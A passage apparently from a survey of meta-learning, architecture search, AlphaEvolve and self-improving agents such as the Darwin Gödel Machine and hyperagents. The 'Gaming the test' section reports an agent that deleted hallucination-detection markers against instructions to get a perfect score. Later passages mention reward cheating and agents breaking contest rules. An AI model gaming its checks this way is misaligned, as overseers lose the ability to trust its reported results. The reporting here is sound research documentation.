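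Removing the oldest network instead of the worst reduces the influence of lucky scores. Training is partly random, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well. If high scorers could stay in the population indefinitely, a lucky one would leave many descendants. When every network is eventually removed, an architecture lasts only if its copies keep scoring well after retraining.

The search trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. Real and colleagues enlarged the best architecture, AmoebaNet-A, by hand and trained it on ImageNet. It reached 82.8% accuracy. A network of similar size that reinforcement learning had found in the same search space reached 82.7%, and the best human design in their comparison reached 81.5%. An even larger version of AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9%. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the two ended with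 similar accuracy. Both did better than random search.

Both methods discarded each candidate's weights after testing it. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) describes ENAS, which reuses them. ENAS keeps one large network that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections, so a new candidate can use weights already trained for earlier ones. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over 1,000 times fewer GPU-hours than the original NASNet search.

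### How much the search contributed

Researchers had often compared their methods with only a few random architectures. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, a leading method that adjusts the architecture by gradient descent. In one version of random search, they trained every candidate briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this with the survivors. In the other, they scored random candidates using shared weights.

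| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search, early stopping | 9 | 3.03% (best run 2.85%) |
| Random search, shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

Random search with shared weights came close to DARTS. NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-B had lower errors, but they came from different search spaces and took at least 200 times as much compute to find. The compute figure for ENAS covers a single search, and Li and Talwalkar suspect that finding a good architecture takes several.

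They also compared the methods on a language task, scored by perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word (lower is better). Random search with shared weights scored 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, and DARTS scored 55.9. Zoph and Le's search had found a new type of recurrent network that scored 62.4, a record in 2016. An ordinary LSTM with fewer than half as many parameters later reached 57.3, mainly through better regularization.

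The search space explains much of this. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 random architectures from the space that DARTS uses. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so even a perfect search could gain little. They also tested eight search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the architectures the method found were less accurate on average than random ones from the same space.

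Human choices outside the search mattered more. Longer training, more varied distortions of the images and other improvements to training raised the accuracy of random architectures by over three percentage points. Yang and colleagues also replaced the usual list of operations with a deliberately poor one, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They attribute the small drop to the overall cell structure, which people had designed.

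Wagner and Altenberg saw this problem of representation in Friedberg's failed programs and Koza's successful ones. The designers of the cells had built a genotype-phenotype map in which almost every mutation gives a working network.

*Joule is FLOP* (2026) reports the opposite case for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Two general-purpose search programs, one of them a genetic algorithm, gained only 0.2% when they had to divide the work in the conventional way. When they could freely assign thousands of pieces of work, they ended up 17% and 21% below the baseline after 20 minutes, because uncoordinated assignments disrupted the chip's use of memory. In two minutes, a scheduling method based on an analysis of the hardware came within 1% of the best choice in its own search space.

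### Evolving whole programs

A search has little left to find if people choose its search space too well. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) therefore removed as much human design as they could, evolving complete learning programs from 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level, without derivatives or any machine learning concepts. Each program had three parts, all initially empty: Setup filled the program's memory with starting values, Predict turned an input into an answer, and Learn changed the memory after seeing the correct answer. Mutations added, removed or altered instructions, or replaced all the instructions in a part with random ones.

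Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for a trivial task, as few as one in a trillion can be good. A single processor core testing 10,000 programs per second would need about three years of random sampling to find one. Evolution did much better because it could build on partial successes. On data labeled by random neural networks, it discovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, even though neither networks nor gradients were built into the space.

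On simple image tasks, the evolved programs outperformed such a network by using known techniques, including averaging the weights over time. When evolution started from an existing program and had little training data, it added random noise much like dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. Evolution could therefore rediscover parts of machine learning from very little, but doing so took a lot of computation. A run lasted five days and typically used 100 to 1,000 processes, so the largest could test up to about four trillion programs.

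The Lion optimizer came from a narrower search. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how Google researchers and a colleague at UCLA evolved update rules as short programs, starting from known optimizers. Even with this head start, each run evaluated 30,000 programs, according to Goldie and colleagues. After the researchers simplified the winner, it came down to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

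plus a term that slightly shrinks the weights. As in Adam, $g$ is the current gradient, $m$ a running average of past gradients and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs one running average per weight where Adam needs two, which saves memory.

Lion matched or beat Adam at training language models, and its advantage grew when each step used more data. In some settings the improvement was small or statistically insignificant. Google uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on search ads, which makes it one of the few machine-discovered update rules in commercial use. Lion is a one-line formula, so engineers can use it much as they would a rule designed by a person.

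### AlphaEvolve

AutoML-Zero made blind changes to its programs, whereas AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop with two main components. A generator, made of language models, takes some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it. The next round starts from the best programs, along with some chosen for variety.

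These changes make sense far more often than blind ones. Like the well-designed cells in architecture search, they fill the space with good candidates, but they don't restrict the search to a fixed list of operations.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several savings in Google's own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and had been in use for over a year when the paper appeared. A simplified circuit went into the design of an upcoming generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel used to train Gemini, the model family it runs on, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

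Such a loop may gain little per round. If making the kernel 23% faster saves only 1% of the total time, the kernel took up about 5% of that time to begin with, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5%. Larger gains have to come from other parts of the system.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had become a regular tool in TPU design by May 2026. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut extra storage writes in Spanner, a large Google database, by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Google made it available to all its cloud customers that July (Beyer, 2026).

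Other groups have succeeded with the same approach. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that sped up kernels for the company's production workloads by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and cut development time from weeks to hours. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still do much of the work of setting up a search, because a user has to write the problem description, the starting program and the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They were in effect running a slower loop around AlphaEvolve's, in which they ran a search, looked at what had gone wrong, changed the goal and tried again.

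### The cost of an outer loop

The computing cost of a search is roughly

$$C_{\text{search}} = K \times n \times c$$

where $K$ is the number of outer steps, $n$ the number of candidates per step and $c$ the cost of one inner run. If language models propose the candidates, as they do in AlphaEvolve and in AI research agents, $c$ also includes the cost of running them. In the AmoebaNet search, $K \times n$ was 20,000 and each inner run took about 3.8 GPU-hours, for a total of some 76,000 GPU-hours. Every further loop multiplies the cost again. Testing 100 versions of that search method, each with a complete search, would take 7.6 million GPU-hours.

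If the result of a search saves a fraction $s$ of each later run, and such a run normally costs $C_{\text{run}}$, the number of runs needed to break even is

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{s \times C_{\text{run}}}$$

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that meta-training VeLO took about ten times as much computing as training GPT-3. An optimizer that saved 20% of the computing in every GPT-3-sized run would need 10 / 0.2 = 50 runs to save that much. Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. With the same 20% saving, it would recover them on training that would otherwise take 22.5 GPU-hours, far less than one run of a large model.

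Achieving the 20% saving is the hard part. VeLO did worse than Adam on the largest models, so it would never break even on those. The saving should also be measured against the best alternative, and Celo2 saved almost nothing compared with Muon. Slower steps can cancel a saving too. If an optimizer needs 20% fewer steps but each takes 1.3 times as long, training takes 4% longer. The result also has to stay useful for all fifty large runs, which may take years, and someone may find a better method by hand in the meantime.

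AlphaEvolve's searches look much more worthwhile because their results apply to so much computing. Recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources for a year saves as much as the company's entire fleet can do in about two and a half days. Unless the search for that scheduling rule used more computing than this, it saved more than it used within a year. The 1% saving on Gemini's training exceeds the computing used to find it after a single training run if the search used less than 1% of that run's computing.

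### Why cheap tests can mislead

Testing 20,000 candidates at the size of GPT-3 would be impractical, so almost all searches use proxies, which are smaller or shorter versions of the real task. AmoebaNet's candidates were small networks that trained for 25 passes through the data, while the final CIFAR-10 networks were larger and trained for 600. AutoML-Zero reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to at most 256. Proxies also greatly reduced the compute needed for architecture search. Li and Talwalkar estimate that each candidate on CIFAR-10 takes four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with shared weights.

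The architecture that performs best on a proxy, such as shorter training or a shallower network, may not perform best on the real task. When Li and Talwalkar trained four architectures from DARTS, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the training data had the highest after 600, and the one that was third after 100 finished first. Yang and colleagues trained shallow and deep versions of 32 random architectures, and about 23% of all pairs changed order between the two depths. But roughly 26% changed order when the researchers retrained the same networks with different random seeds, so much of the disagreement between depths was noise among nearly equal candidates.

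A simple model shows how much a weak proxy limits a search. Suppose candidates' scores on the proxy and on the real task both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. Testing 1,000 candidates on the proxy and keeping the best gives, on average, as good a result as testing 12 on the real task, so the proxy is worth using only if each test takes less than about an eightieth as much compute as a real one. Testing 10,000 candidates on the proxy is equivalent to only 23 real tests, so making the search ten times larger gains little unless the proxy also improves.

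Proxies can also be biased, as with the short unrolls that made learned optimizers take steps that were too small. The search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) may be another case. Like Lion's, it produced an update based on the sign of the gradient. It scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and the optimizer it found averages squared gradients over roughly the last 16 steps, where Adam normally averages over about 1,000. Fast-changing averages may suit short runs but be too noisy for long ones, and the paper recommends testing this.

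One remedy is to use more compute per test as the number of candidates shrinks. Li and Talwalkar's early stopping does this, and Lion's search retested its best programs on larger tasks. It is better if the real task takes little compute, because then no proxy is needed. This probably explains much of AlphaEvolve's success with kernels, since a computer can run a kernel at full size in a fraction of a second. However, *Joule is FLOP* found that short timing tests rank kernels incorrectly when a chip runs at its power limit, as it does in sustained use.

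### The bitter lesson

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. For example, chess programs that searched deeply beat those built around an expert's understanding of the game. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing. The lesson is bitter because building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but later holds back progress.

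Supporters of meta-learning can also cite Sutton's "bitter lesson", because architectures and update rules are human knowledge too, and an outer loop replaces the work of designing them with computation. Clune cited Sutton for this reason when he argued that AI-generating algorithms would benefit from the growth of computing. He acknowledged that architecture search was expensive, but pointed out that training deep networks had also been expensive in 2010.

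The lesson can also count against meta-learning. A larger run of a plain method may make better use of extra computing than an outer loop does. Many outer loops also depend on much human knowledge, such as the cells in architecture search. On this view, next-word prediction with a standard transformer is the simple and general method, and an elaborate search for small improvements is the kind of cleverness Sutton warned about.

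The break-even calculation suggests either side could be right, depending on the compute budget. A search might use as much compute as ten GPT-3 training runs and cut the compute needed for later training by 20%. A lab with enough compute for 11 runs could put all of it into one large model. If it did the search first, it would have one run's worth left, equivalent to 1.25 runs with the better method. A lab with enough compute for 1,000 runs would have 990 left after the search, equivalent to about 1,240. The two options are equal at a budget of 50 runs.

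This assumes that the saving stays at 20% as models grow, which is the main point in dispute. An experiment could test this by giving two teams the same total amount of computing. One team would use it all to train with the best hand-designed method, and the other would use part of it to search for a method, including failed attempts, and the rest to train. The first team's total should also include the experiments behind the hand-designed method, since people train many networks before they settle on a design. The comparison could be repeated with, say, 1, 10 and 100 units of computing. If the searched method's lead grew with scale, that would support Clune's reading, while a shrinking lead would favor a larger training run without the search.

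The existing evidence covers only parts of this experiment. Huang and colleagues' learned optimizer lost its lead over Muon on the largest language model, as we would expect if the case against meta-learning were right. DiscoRL's rule kept improving with more meta-training, which favors meta-learning, but the comparisons with hand-designed rules did not count the computing used for that training. Li and Talwalkar compared search methods at roughly equal search budgets, but did not compare them with a larger training run.

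## Learners that modify their own way of improving

Every outer loop described so far has settings that people chose. AmoebaNet's search kept a population of 100 networks, and Celo2's meta-training measured success over segments of 50 steps. Another loop could tune these numbers, but it would have its own settings. Miconi added a third loop. However many loops are added, the top one stays fixed and limits what the loops below it can find.

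Researchers have tried two ways around this regress. One is to keep adding levels until the choices at the top hardly matter. The other is a self-referential learner, which can change its own improvement procedure and so needs no separate level above it.

### Stacked optimizers

Kartik Chandra and colleagues tested stacks of optimizers in *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer* (2022). In the simplest case, gradient descent trains a network and also adjusts its own step size $\alpha$. If $g_{t-1}$ and $g_t$ are the last two gradients, the rule for the step size is

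$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \kappa\, (g_t \cdot g_{t-1})$$

The step size $\alpha$ grows when the two gradients point in similar directions, because the last step was too short, and shrinks when they point in opposite directions, because the last step overshot. The same method can adjust $\kappa$, the step size for updating $\alpha$, then the step size for updating $\kappa$, and so on.

For example, suppose a single weight $w$ has the loss $w^2/2$ and starts at 10, and $\kappa$ is 0.001. Starting step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001 differ tenfold, but after one update they become 0.109 and 0.101. The step size now depends mainly on $\kappa$, which a further level can adjust. Chandra and colleagues found that, for several types of network, taller stacks depended less on their starting values. This saves people the work of tuning, but it doesn't mean that each level makes learning faster than the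 level below it did.

### Optimizers that train themselves

In 2020, Luke Metz and colleagues, who later built VeLO, meta-trained an optimizer on thousands of tasks in the usual way, with a hand-designed optimizer adjusting its meta-parameters. They then used the finished optimizer in place of the hand-designed one to meta-train a new copy of itself from scratch. This worked even though meta-training an optimizer was very different from the tasks it had trained on.

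"Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers" (2021) used no hand-designed optimizer. A population of learned optimizers started with random weights and trained one another, while a selection scheme favored the better ones. Progress was slow at first because random optimizers are bad at training anything. As the optimizers improved, they also became better at training themselves, and progress sped up.

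This is real acceleration, at least for a while. But the optimizers started out nearly useless, so they had a lot of room to improve. Because each training task has a lowest possible loss, progress on a fixed set of tasks must eventually slow. The self-improvement also still depended on a selection scheme that people had designed.

### When gains add up to a limit

Suppose one extra level of improvement makes a system learn twice as fast, the next multiplies its speed by 1.5, the next by 1.25, and so on, with each level adding half as much as the last. Even infinitely many levels would give a total speedup of only

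$$2 \times 1.5 \times 1.25 \times 1.125 \times \dots \approx 4.8$$

The first three levels already give 3.75. Each further loop also multiplies the computation required, so there would soon be no reason to add more.

The total speedup depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the factors were 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on, $n$ levels would give a speedup of $n + 1$, which grows without limit. In general, the total stays finite exactly when the fractional gains (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on in the first example) have a finite sum.

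A self-referential loop could do better, because each improvement also helps to find the next. Let $a_k$ be the fractional gain in round $k$. In the stack above, $a_{k+1} = a_k/2$. Now suppose improvements become harder to find at the same rate, but each gain also grows in proportion to the latest improvement in the search:

$$a_{k+1} = \frac{a_k\,(1 + a_k)}{2}$$

A small difference in the first round's gain determines whether the system's ability levels off or grows without limit. If the first round doubles ability, so that $a_0 = 1$, every later round doubles it too. If the first gain is only 90%, the next ones are 86%, 79% and 71%, and ability levels off at about 61 times its starting level. If the first gain is 110%, the next ones are 116% and 124%, and the gains keep growing.

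The formula is an illustration, and it counts rounds rather than time. It shows that a sharp threshold can separate searches that improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty from those that don't.

### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In 1993 Schmidhuber applied the idea of his 1987 thesis to neural networks, designing a network that could read and change all of its own weights. Some of its outputs gave the address of a weight, and others set that weight's new value.

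A network has far more weights than neurons, so changing one weight at a time is slow. A layer that connects 100 neurons to 100 others has 10,000 weights. Later designs produce two lists of 100 numbers and multiply every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives 10,000 changes at once.

A network that changes its own weights can in principle learn, learn to learn, and so on without separate levels. But Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, pointed out that it can't compute anything more than an ordinary recurrent network can, because a large enough recurrent network could store the other network's weights in its memory and simulate the changes. Both kinds of network normally need an outer loop to find good starting values.

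Some researchers have tried to do without an outer loop, meaning a separate optimizer that proposes changes to the learner. Their network starts with random weights and makes every change to itself as it acts. The system keeps many of the resulting versions and runs those with higher average rewards more often.

On a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0, the network found the better arm after about 40 modifications. Hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result, did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart, performance improved faster with self-modification than with hill climbing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber took this as a sign that selection had favored networks that were better at modifying themselves, as well as better at balancing. When the rewards of the two bandit arms were swapped at random times, networks that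 received the reward as an input learned to switch arms.

The paper acknowledges that its tests are very small. It also leaves open whether running better versions more often is itself a simple outer loop. The networks generate all the changes, but a human-written rule still determines which ones survive.

An earlier method of Schmidhuber's, the success-story algorithm, kept a single history of self-modifications and undid recent ones when the average reward fell. A precedent in symbolic AI was Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on a person who judged the results and removed unproductive rules.

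### The Gödel machine

One way to avoid bad self-modifications is to demand a proof that each change will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after it has found such a proof. Its goal is to maximize its expected future reward,

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

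where $s$ is the state of the machine, including its code, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards, the cost of computation and whatever is known about the environment. The proof searcher tries out possible rewrites of the code, each paired with a proof. When a proof shows that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the change.

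A valid proof shows that rewriting the code now is better than leaving it alone and continuing to search, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement that would block a larger one. The rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, which therefore doesn't need a separate, fixed program to improve it.

The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so even with unlimited computing, the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs would take too long to find.

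Engineers adopt useful changes without proof all the time. They use Adam and transformers because these worked well in experiments. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that a self-modifying learner's reliance on proofs should not worry anyone, because people can't do much without a proof either. Whether a coding program would benefit from a new tool for running tests, for example, depends on how its language model was trained and on the tasks it is given, and no one can write down axioms that cover all of that.

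### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to prove that a self-modification helps and tests it instead. The system starts with a simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent changes its own program, and the system scores the new version on a coding benchmark. The language model stays frozen, so the agent improves by finding better tools and ways of working for the same model.

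Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. **Self-editing.** The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. **Testing.** The new agent attempts ten tasks, and then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

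The chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has offspring. Once the better agent has nine, the two are about equally likely. As in POET, a mediocre design thus stays available in case it leads somewhere.

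After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. Among the open-source agents designed by people and checked by the benchmark's team, the best scored 51% on the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to replace specific pieces of text instead of rewriting whole files. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose among them.

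Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These results come from smaller sets of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

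More than half the gain on each benchmark appeared even when the first agent made every change. Self-improvement added the other 10 or 11 points. The agents may also have become better at modifying code, since 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the changes.

However, one run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version in which the first agent made every change. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds rather than on the same budget. The cheaper version's gains had tapered off early, so more money may not have helped it much, but the researchers did not test this.

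The improvements sometimes carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini showed little improvement with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. Its changes may have corrected weaknesses that the other models didn't have.

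### Gaming the test

Replacing proof with a test creates a new risk that a change could raise the score without improving the agent. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the system to fix a fault in which the language model, given long inputs, sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and invented the output. To detect the fault, they had the program add markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

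One agent got a perfect score after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect the fault, which was still there. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately, partly by keeping better records and deleting invented tool calls from the output.

The researchers hid the checking code from the agents, and report that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. In the main experiments, they inspected the records and found no agents with hard-coded solutions to specific tests. A self-improving system can compound the effects of gaming, because an agent with an undeserved high score is more likely to become a parent.

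### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes well will also produce better agents. In October 2025 Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that the two often differ. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by the results of its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

$$\text{score of agent } a = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

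Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks, but its three offspring solve only 12 each, so its clade (the agent and its offspring) has solved 27.5% overall. A second agent solves 24, and its three offspring solve 30 each, so its clade has solved 47.5%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to select the first agent as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to select the second.

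The new system's measure is close to Frans and Witkowski's definition of evolvability, which is based on how fit a genome's descendants are. In the researchers' tests on SWE-bench and Polyglot, the system produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and used less processor time. But people chose the measure's formula, and because it depends on descendants, it is little help in judging a new agent.

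### Hyperagents

Coding is a special case because an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at changing its own code, whereas learning to write better poems would not give it that skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used an unchanging diagnosis step written for coding.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first released in March, revised in November) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which performs tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent is initially told little more than to modify any part of the code. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

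The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced with a walking task, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly only teaches the robot to stand tall, while a better reward function gets it to jump. The results are medians of five runs.

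| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable meta agent and the archive both seem to matter. But hyperagents' lead over the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks was not statistically significant. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, they improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

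The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review also overstates what the agents learned about papers. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. During one run, an agent accepted 99% of papers and still scored 0.49, so answering in the right format is enough to score about 0.5.

The meta agents developed useful methods of their own. They recorded the scores of earlier versions and noted what had gone wrong, for example that one version rejected too many papers and a later one accepted too many. One agent added a check for such lopsided answers. These methods could help on almost any task, so the researchers tested whether they transferred to grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, which the agents had never done.

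They measured this with improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent gets $k$ attempts to produce a better task agent, and can't change itself during the test. If $A$ is the starting task agent and $A^{*}$ is the best of the new ones, chosen on separate validation problems, then

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{test score of } A^{*} - \text{test score of } A$$

Zhang and colleagues chose a hyperagent to transfer from each earlier run by measuring how much each agent's descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to distant descendants. They subtracted the agent's own score, just as Andreas Wagner subtracts a molecule's own fitness when he tests whether a mutation enhances evolvability.

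With 50 attempts, the results were as follows.

| Part transferred | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave no improvement on this task. These results are the clearest evidence in the study that a system improved its ability to improve, and that the improvement was not tied to one task. However, the starting agents again scored zero because of the format, while random guessing among the four possible grades would score about 25%.

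The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of self-modification, hyperagents that started from a transferred agent reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference. Experience from other tasks gave the transferred agents a head start, much as Wagner's mutations did, but little or no lasting advantage.

In a further experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In every run they soon wrote versions of a standard method that balances picking high-scoring options against trying neglected ones. The average score over the two tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was significant.

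Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest this may be because the tasks and tests were fixed. They also say that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or objective, so self-reference extends the limit without removing it.

The frozen language model is probably the most important part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that its agents do not modify, since it writes every change to their code and performs most of each task. The agents could in principle improve the model too, by rewriting the code that trains it. "Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" leaves this for future work because training such models takes so much computing.

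## AI agents that do AI research

An AI research agent, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, works on the code that trains language models. It reads a training program, proposes a change, runs the program to see whether the change helps, and then keeps or discards the change. AlphaEvolve did this for one small part of Gemini's training.

In classical meta-learning, people decide in advance what the outer loop can adjust, and the outer loop learns only from the runs it carries out. An agent built on a language model can change anything that can be written as code, and the model has already been trained on much of the published work on machine learning. But finding a better optimizer doesn't make the agent better at finding optimizers. The process becomes self-improving only when a lab uses the finding to train its next model and that model turns out to be better at research.

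### Small public tests

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a target loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Muon, the optimizer that learned optimizers have struggled to beat, came out of this contest.

According to an April 2026 classification of the records, simple or moderately difficult changes made training about 21 times as fast. For example, switching to a newly released software library gave a 30% speedup. Deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed a further factor of about 1.5. Much of the progress therefore came from work that suits agents because it doesn't require great originality.

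Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a person. None of the four relied on a deep idea, though one agent found a bug that people had missed for months: the program was ignoring one of its settings. Recent human records mostly didn't rely on deep ideas either, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The records also leave out failed attempts and how much computing each agent used.

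In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple program that runs this loop. An agent edits a single training file, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. Over about two days, Karpathy's agent tried some 700 changes to a small language model and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the training time it needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

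Another track of the speedrun fixes the model and data and counts training steps, so contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, worked on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took roughly 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

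The agents were good at testing settings and combining methods, but the methods came mostly from people. A variant of Muon that became central to the best results came from code a human contestant had published. Claude Code found it only after the researchers restarted the agent. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also kept adding components without checking whether the old ones still helped, and a late round of removing components and retuning improved the record by about 20 steps. People stepped in about 100 times, usually to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the contest's rules or become fixated on one method.

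The runs took 1.4 GPU-hours each on average. If 2% fewer steps means 2% less computing, the search would save as much computing as it used only after about 500,000 runs of this size. It could do so much sooner if the findings carry over to large models, as Muon did.

An agent can also improve its score without improving the training. Training is partly random, so an agent that repeats a run often enough will eventually get a lucky score, which is why the speedrun requires statistical evidence. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026), Recursive Superintelligence, the company Clune co-founded, also described attempts at reward cheating. In a closed loop, such a false improvement could end up in the next model.

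### Tests of original research

All these tasks start with a working program and a score to improve. In InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, agents must invent a training method as good as one that people recently published and the agents have never seen. The human method in the first round was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

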